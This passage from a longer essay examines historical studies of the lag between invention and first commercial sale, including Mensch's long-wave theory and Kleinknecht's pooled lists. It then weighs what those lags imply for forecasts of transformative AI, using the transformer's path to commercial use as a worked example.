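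Many of the differences between the averages are hard to interpret because the samples are small. If Enos's thirty-five products were a random sample from a larger population, that population's mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 19 years. For Battelle's nine innovations, the corresponding range is about 12 to 24 years. The two ranges overlap a great deal, so the gap between the means of 13.6 and 18.2 years could easily be due to chance. For Haustein and Neuwirth's 182 cases, the range is roughly 26 to 34 years, which is too far from Enos's for chance to be a good explanation. Haustein and Neuwirth must have chosen different kinds of inventions than Enos did, dated them differently, or both.

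These ranges understate the uncertainty in the studies' estimates because none of the samples was random. Enos preferred products that were easy to date, and there is no formula for calculating how far that moved his average.

### Mensch's waves

Mensch used dates like these to study a larger question, whether radical innovations come in bursts. Some economists believe that growth and prices rise and fall in long waves of about fifty years. In 1939 Schumpeter proposed that bursts of radical innovation cause the upswings. In a 1940 review, Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had neither shown that these bursts occur nor explained why they should.

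In 1975 Mensch dated basic innovations and found that they clustered in depressions, such as those of the 1880s and the 1930s. *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (Ayres, 1989) summarizes his explanation, which is that investors see no reason to risk money on a radically new product when business is good, but become more willing when the old industries stagnate. On this theory the lag depends heavily on the state of the economy, and an invention made early in a boom may have to wait for the next slump.

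This argument needs more accurate dates than calculating an average lag does. A depression lasts perhaps a decade, so moving an innovation by ten years can take it out of the cluster. The self-winding watch is hardly a basic innovation, but it illustrates the problem. Enos dates its release to 1928, before the Depression, while the textbook dates it to 1939, near the Depression's end.

Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete criticized Mensch's data in 1981, questioning whether his source was representative, how he had selected innovations from it, and how he had dated each one. Mansfield was also skeptical. Freeman's group also explained growth differently, giving more weight to the spread of a technology than to its first appearance. As Ayres describes their account, an upswing can come from technologies that firms introduced tentatively much earlier and that took a long time to improve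 and find uses for. If that is right, even an accurate date of first commercial use is the wrong one for explaining growth.

Kleinknecht concluded that the critics were right about Mensch's list, which had too few innovations from the early years of the upswings. He still found waves, but broader ones than Mensch's clusters. He pooled the three lists, counting an innovation once for each list it appeared in, and compared the number of innovations per year in different periods. From the later nineteenth century on, significantly more innovations per year occurred in periods that began about twelve years before each long upswing in growth. Shifting the periods to ten or fifteen years before the upswing made little difference. The evidence for earlier times was very poor.

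Freeman and his colleagues came to accept that innovations might bunch together in some periods, but they disagreed with Mensch about the cause. Solomou, another critic of Mensch, argued in 1986 that the innovation dates were consistent with purely random variation. Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had tested the wrong periods, looking for Mensch's narrow clusters in data that showed broad waves.

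The pooling of three lists is a weak point in Kleinknecht's case. He reasoned that innovations on all three were the safest choices and deserved the most weight. But Haustein and Neuwirth had deliberately included Mensch's 90 cases, so a single choice by Mensch often counts at least twice. Kleinknecht reports a similar pattern when he leaves Mensch's list out, but that does not remove the cases that Haustein and Neuwirth took from it. *Breaking the Waves*, a later study that tests for clusters with a statistical method for counts of events, reuses this material by building its series of basic innovations from earlier ones.

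Haustein and Neuwirth were doubtful about regular waves. They found no dominant fifty-year cycle in any single series, only weaker ones when they compared two series, such as innovations and industrial production. They began their paper by remarking that "scientists like to make the irregular regular", and they warned that their measures of invention and innovation were not exact.

### What rough dates can settle

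The best defense of the lag studies is that an average needs much less precise dates than a theory of waves does. Kleinknecht noticed that compilers often gave different years for the same innovation, but that most of the differences were only a few years. Of the eight innovations that both Enos and Klein dated, four have identical lags in the two studies, and three more have lags within three years of each other. This agreement is less impressive because seven of the eight pairs go back at least partly to Jewkes, but it does show that two people reading the same histories will usually get similar answers.

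Random errors also tend to cancel out in an average. If each of Enos's thirty-five lags were wrong by about five years in either direction, the error in the mean would typically be less than a year (5 ÷ √35, or about 0.85). But dating errors are not always random. The textbook's lags are longer than Enos's for all five products that both cover, and adding more products would not remove a consistent difference.

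The studies agree on the order of magnitude. Thirty-one of Enos's thirty-five lags are between 3 and 50 years, as are all nine of Battelle's, all twenty in Klein's chemical table and fifteen of the textbook's eighteen. Redating an invention by a decade would seldom move its lag out of that range. The studies are therefore good evidence that major inventions that reached the market usually took years or decades to do so, rather than months or centuries.

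These dates are easily good enough to show that the Commission would have been wrong to assume that the typical invention of 1965 would be on sale in 1966, but not to settle how long a patent should last, which was the question that interested Klein. An American patent then ran for 17 years from issue, most other developed countries had or were about to adopt a term of 20 years from filing, and Japan allowed 15 years from publication. Those terms differ by only a few years, while the published lags for xerography alone range from 13 years to about 25.

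## The lags as a baseline for AI

In 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress used past lags to forecast that most of the discoveries that would be economically important in the next decade were already in commercial development. Its chapter on the pace of change did not list these discoveries, so anyone checking the forecast has to choose them with hindsight.

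By an informal count, the forecast did well. Mainframe computers, integrated circuits, jet airliners, container ships and office copiers all changed American business between 1966 and 1976, and firms were selling or using them all before 1966. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but its largest effects came after 1976. The pocket calculator is a better counterexample, since it went on sale in the early 1970s and had largely replaced the slide rule by 1976. But it used integrated circuits, which firms had sold since the early 1960s.

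The forecast was also hard to get wrong, because it covered only "most" of the discoveries with a "significant" effect, and ten years is a short time for a discovery to spread from the laboratory to a large part of the economy. The Commission noted that steam and diesel locomotives had run side by side for at least thirty years, and that the DC-3, an airliner from the 1930s, was still flying.

The Commission also made a forecast in a debate that resembles the current one about AI. Some people in the 1960s thought the United States would soon produce so much with so little labor that paid work would become obsolete. The Commission disagreed and expected no sharp break in technical progress before 1976. No such break came, and American productivity growth slowed after 1973, although the Commission had thought that progress might speed up.

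The same rule would have done worse fifty years later. Someone who applied it in 2016 would have expected the important technologies of 2026 to be in commercial development already. But Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and by 2025 chatbots built on it had hundreds of millions of users. A defender of the rule could reply that the transformer only improved on neural networks, which were already in commercial use in 2016. Whether the rule failed therefore depends on what counts as the invention.

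### Who argues that AI will arrive slowly

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it to arrive slowly often argue that important technologies have usually taken decades to get from a first working version to a large economic effect, so AI probably will too. They are using past technologies as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate for a new one.

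Matthew Barnett made an argument of this kind in 2021, giving the delay before a technology becomes widely used as one of three reasons to expect transformative AI later than other forecasters did. His other two reasons were that people overestimate how general the latest AI is and that regulation will slow AI down. Some who accepted the point about delay thought it justified adding about five years to a forecast, not several decades.

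Barnett's interval runs from a technology's first development to its wide impact. Enos's lag ends with the first sale, which can come long before wide impact. So even if Enos's averages were perfectly accurate, they would cover only the early part of the delay Barnett had in mind.

Barnett has since become more optimistic about speed. In a conversation reported in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected the American economy to be growing by more than 5 percent a year by about 2035–40. Ege Erdil, his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, did not expect such growth until 2055–60 or later. Erdil stresses that AI has been slow to acquire common sense, handle routine physical tasks and act on its own over long periods. His case depends little on how long past inventions took.

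In the Epoch AI essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil gives a median of 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Extrapolating AI's economic impact would give about a decade, but he assumes that the trend will slow. Both men's estimates date from 2025, and newer results on AI's abilities could change them.

The best-known historical argument is by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades". They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

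Narayanan and Kapoor use nearly the same terms as the economists of the 1960s. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption and diffusion follow, as people and organizations decide to use the products and then change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. Since they treat innovation as a continuing activity rather than the date of a first sale, their framework has no single lag to compare with Enos's.

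*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also credits other sources for its historical evidence, namely the classic theory of how innovations diffuse and Jeffrey Ding's work on the gap between innovation and diffusion in competition between countries. Most of the decades in its forecast come after the first sale, so the forecast could hold even if AI had no lag between invention and first sale.

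The guide distinguishes between deployment, which gives people access to a capability, and diffusion, which requires them to use it in ways that matter. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from only 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

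These examples involve different kinds of obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them, so a change in one product removed much of that barrier. Their example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, is better evidence for a delay of decades because no software company can remove that obstacle by redesigning its product.

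*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* similarly argues that new technologies have usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expected. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. The essay predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, so it uses history to check extreme forecasts rather than to date AI's spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main view as AI has improved, but have given more attention to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and makes itself better. In their guide, they argued that this would not remove obstacles outside the technology, but admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, and argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory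 will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization to study these obstacles. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organizational change will mostly determine how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions can and should make such steps faster, so they do not treat the historical pace as fixed.

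### The reply that AI is different

People who expect a fast arrival reply that AI could eventually help firms work out how to use it, which steam engines and nylon could not do. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. If it does, past technologies are a poor guide, because none of them could replace human labor in general.

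He also describes how AI might get there. A company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and use the recordings to train its next model. The company can then repeat this for other tasks, including managing other AI systems. Advances in robotics could extend the method to physical work.

A firm would not have to reorganize itself to use a sufficiently capable AI. Firms already hire people, explain jobs to them and assign them work, and the AI could fill the same position. AI systems could also start their own firms and compete with those that were slow to adopt AI. On this view, much of the historical delay came from people having to learn new tools, and it would shrink if AI could learn the job itself.

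Narayanan and Kapoor do not think more capable AI would solve the problem, because many of the delays are not caused by a lack of ability. A brilliant AI employee would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a legislature to change the law. In their experience, AI also tends to speed up parts of the work that were not holding it back, because earlier technologies had already made those parts efficient.

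Both replies are partly right, but they apply to different kinds of work. Writing software or preparing a marketing plan needs few outside permissions, so an AI with a human employee's abilities could spread through such work quickly. Testing a drug takes time even if everyone involved is brilliant. The lag studies offer almost no evidence on how much of the economy resembles each case, because their inventions are mostly physical goods and none can do the full range of a human employee's work.

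The argument from history has another difficulty, even if AI is not a special case. Someone in 1981 could have argued that technologies take forty or fifty years to have a large effect and concluded that AI would transform the economy in the 2020s. Someone making the same argument in 2021 would have put the transformation in the 2060s or 2070s. They cannot both be right, so the argument needs a rule for which date to count from, and the transformer shows how difficult it is to set one.

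### When did the transformer become an invention?

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. The transformer is a neural network that processes a passage by calculating how relevant each part is to every other part. It can do this for the whole passage at once, which makes it well suited to training on large amounts of text. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* described working transformers that translated between languages.

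The models companies later sold were much larger and differed in some parts, but they kept the transformer's basic design. That makes 2017 a reasonable date for the invention under the rule Enos used for his wider sample.

Google announced in October 2019 that its search engine was using BERT, a language model built on the transformer. This was a commercial use because search earns money from advertising, even though nobody bought BERT itself. The lag from the transformer's invention in 2017 was two years. A company may have used a transformer earlier in a translation service without announcing it, in which case the lag would be shorter.

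OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface through which other companies could use its GPT-3 model, in June 2020. Counting to that date instead gives a lag of three years. Counting to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives five, although ChatGPT, which made the technology famous, was not its first commercial use.

The starting date makes a much larger difference. The table below ends every lag in 2019.

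| Starting point | Year | Lag to 2019 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's mathematical model of neurons | 1943 | 76 |
| Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network that could learn | 1958 | 61 |
| Paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers | 1986 | 33 |
| First translation network with an attention mechanism | 2014 | 5 |
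| Transformer | 2017 | 2 |

If the count starts in 1943, the transformer took almost as long to reach commercial use as the fluorescent lamp, which took 79 years by Enos's dates. Both lags are long because McCulloch and Pitts, like Becquerel, had an essential idea but were a long way from anything a company could sell.

The longer lags in this table also combine the start of one invention with the first use of another. If the invention is the perceptron of 1958, its lag should end with the first commercial use of any neural network. Banks were using neural networks to read checks by the mid-1990s, well before the transformer, so that lag was less than forty years. The check readers came only about ten years after the 1986 paper.

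Self-driving cars took longer to reach commercial use than transformers did, so AI does not have one typical lag. In 2005 several cars completed a 132-mile desert course without drivers in a U.S. Department of Defense race. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began a paid taxi service in Arizona in December 2018, at first with a human in the car as a precaution. Those dates give a lag of 13 years, close to the mean of Enos's thirty-five products. Counting from the first experimental self-driving cars of the 1980s would add about twenty years.

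### Before the invention and after the first sale

A lag begins with an invention, so forecasters cannot use it to predict when an invention will happen. This matters if transformative AI needs a method that nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster would then have to add three periods: the time until the invention, the lag from invention to first sale, and the time from first sale to a large economic effect. Enos measured only the second. Inventions often take about eight years to reach the market, but the missing method could itself be twenty years away.

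If instead no further invention is needed, and larger and better-trained transformers will be enough, the lag is already over, because companies have been selling the technology for years. The technology would still have to be improved and put into wide use, and Enos's average doesn't help estimate how long either will take. In oil cracking, later improvements mattered as much as the original processes.

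The Commission made much the same point in 1966, writing that a discovery begins to affect the economy only when the resulting product wins wide commercial acceptance, not when it first goes on sale. It allowed perhaps another five years after the first sale for that acceptance. The first commercial transformer came in 2019, so five more years would have been 2024.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, thinks most people had still gained little from AI two years after that. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and suggested that the revolution could take a century. He was writing mainly about households, which have gained few new physical goods. AI could have a large effect on software companies or investment before it changes how families eat or travel.

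Other studies give very different dates for wide use. Mansfield's average of five to ten years implies that half the firms in an industry would begin using the transformer by 2024–29. The median of 32 years in Gross and colleagues' study implies that it would reach one-fifth of its peak use in 2049. Both can be true, because a firm can begin using a technology long before it uses much of it. Neither milestone would mean that the technology had transformed the economy.

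### A conditional estimate

Enos's table provides an estimate of the chance that an invention still unsold after nine years will reach the market in the next five. Fourteen of his thirty-five lags were longer than nine years. Eight of those lasted from ten to fourteen years, so the estimate is 8 ÷ 14, or 57 percent.

Nine years is also the time from the transformer's invention in 2017 to 2026. A forecaster might treat the transformer as the invention and transformative AI as the product. Because transformative AI has not arrived in those nine years, the forecaster would put its chance of arriving by 2031 at 57 percent.

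That use of the estimate replaces first sale, the event that ends Enos's lags, with a different event. The transformer had been sold by 2019, so it belongs with the inventions that were already on the market after nine years. The 57 percent applies to an invention from 2017 that has not yet gone on sale, such as a promising design for a robot.

The estimate assumes that the invention will eventually succeed. If Mansfield's failure rates for company projects applied, about 81 in 100 projects would still not have reached the market after nine years, and most of those never would. Only about 7 of the 81, or about 9 percent, would reach it in the next five years.

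The estimate also assumes that 2017 is the right starting date. The table below repeats the calculation for other dates a forecaster might choose for the invention behind transformative AI. Each row is based on the number of years from the starting date to 2026 and covers the five years after that.

| Supposed invention | Years already waited | Enos's lags longer than that | Ended within the next five years | Estimated chance by 2031 |
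|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Image-recognition network AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Moving the invention date from 2017 back to 2012 cuts the estimate from 57 percent to zero. The zero is not credible. It appears only because Enos happened to have no lags between 15 and 21 years, and a slightly different list of products would have filled the gap. The other rows come from the same small sample, so they are uncertain too. Even if Enos had chosen his products at random, fourteen cases would be consistent with a true chance anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

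The forecast also depends on which past inventions the forecaster uses. In Klein's table of chemical innovations, nine lags lasted longer than nine years, and six of those (67 percent) ended within the next five. In Battelle's table, which includes the pacemaker, crops and magnetic materials, seven lags lasted longer than nine years, and only one (14 percent) ended within the next five. A forecaster using Klein's table would therefore arrive at a probability almost five times as high as one using Battelle's.

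Correcting Enos's most doubtful dates matters less. If the fluorescent lamp dates from 1926 and the cotton picker from 1927, their lags become 12 and 15 years. Fourteen lags are still longer than nine years, and nine of those end within the next five years, so the estimate rises only to 64 percent. Shortening a lag from 79 years to 12 affects this estimate less than it affects the mean, because the lag is still longer than nine years and remains among the fourteen.

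### What could make the lag shorter or longer

Software needs no factory to make each copy, but that alone would not explain a lag as short as the transformer's. Enos put the lag for fluid cracking at 13 years, and Jersey spent only two of those building its first plant.

AI also depends on large plants, the data centers where companies train and run the most capable models. These take time to build and need special chips and a lot of electricity. But a company that already has a data center can offer a new model to all its customers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of deployment is now almost instantaneous, though they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

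A bigger change would come if AI did part of the development. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI systems have progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

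Engineers developing a product can often test whether a design works, but deciding what to build and finding out whether anyone wants it are more open-ended. AI may therefore speed up much of the engineering before it can reliably supply the original idea. Findings about what AI can do may be out of date within months.

Pesticides illustrate both the benefits and the limits of faster engineering. The compounds in Klein's example took 97 months on average, and the last 42 came after the first petition to the regulator. If AI made everything before that petition ten times faster, the first 55 months would shrink to 5.5, but the total would still be 47.5 months, almost half the original. A hundredfold speedup of the early work would save only about five more months.

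For a chatbot the second stage can be very short, because a company can release it and fix problems later. Other uses of AI may be more like pesticides or self-driving cars. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks whether even very general AI might be impossible to develop without real-world use. If a system has to learn a job by doing it, developers need customers who will let it practice while it still makes mistakes. Those trials would be part of the lag, and faster computers would not shorten them much.

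Resistance to AI could also slow the technology itself. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster deployment causes more economic and social friction, which lengthens each round of development and weakens the incentive to continue. If so, the transformer's short lag may be a poor guide to later systems. Google could add BERT to its search engine without most users noticing, but a company trying to replace a hospital's doctors would meet far more opposition.
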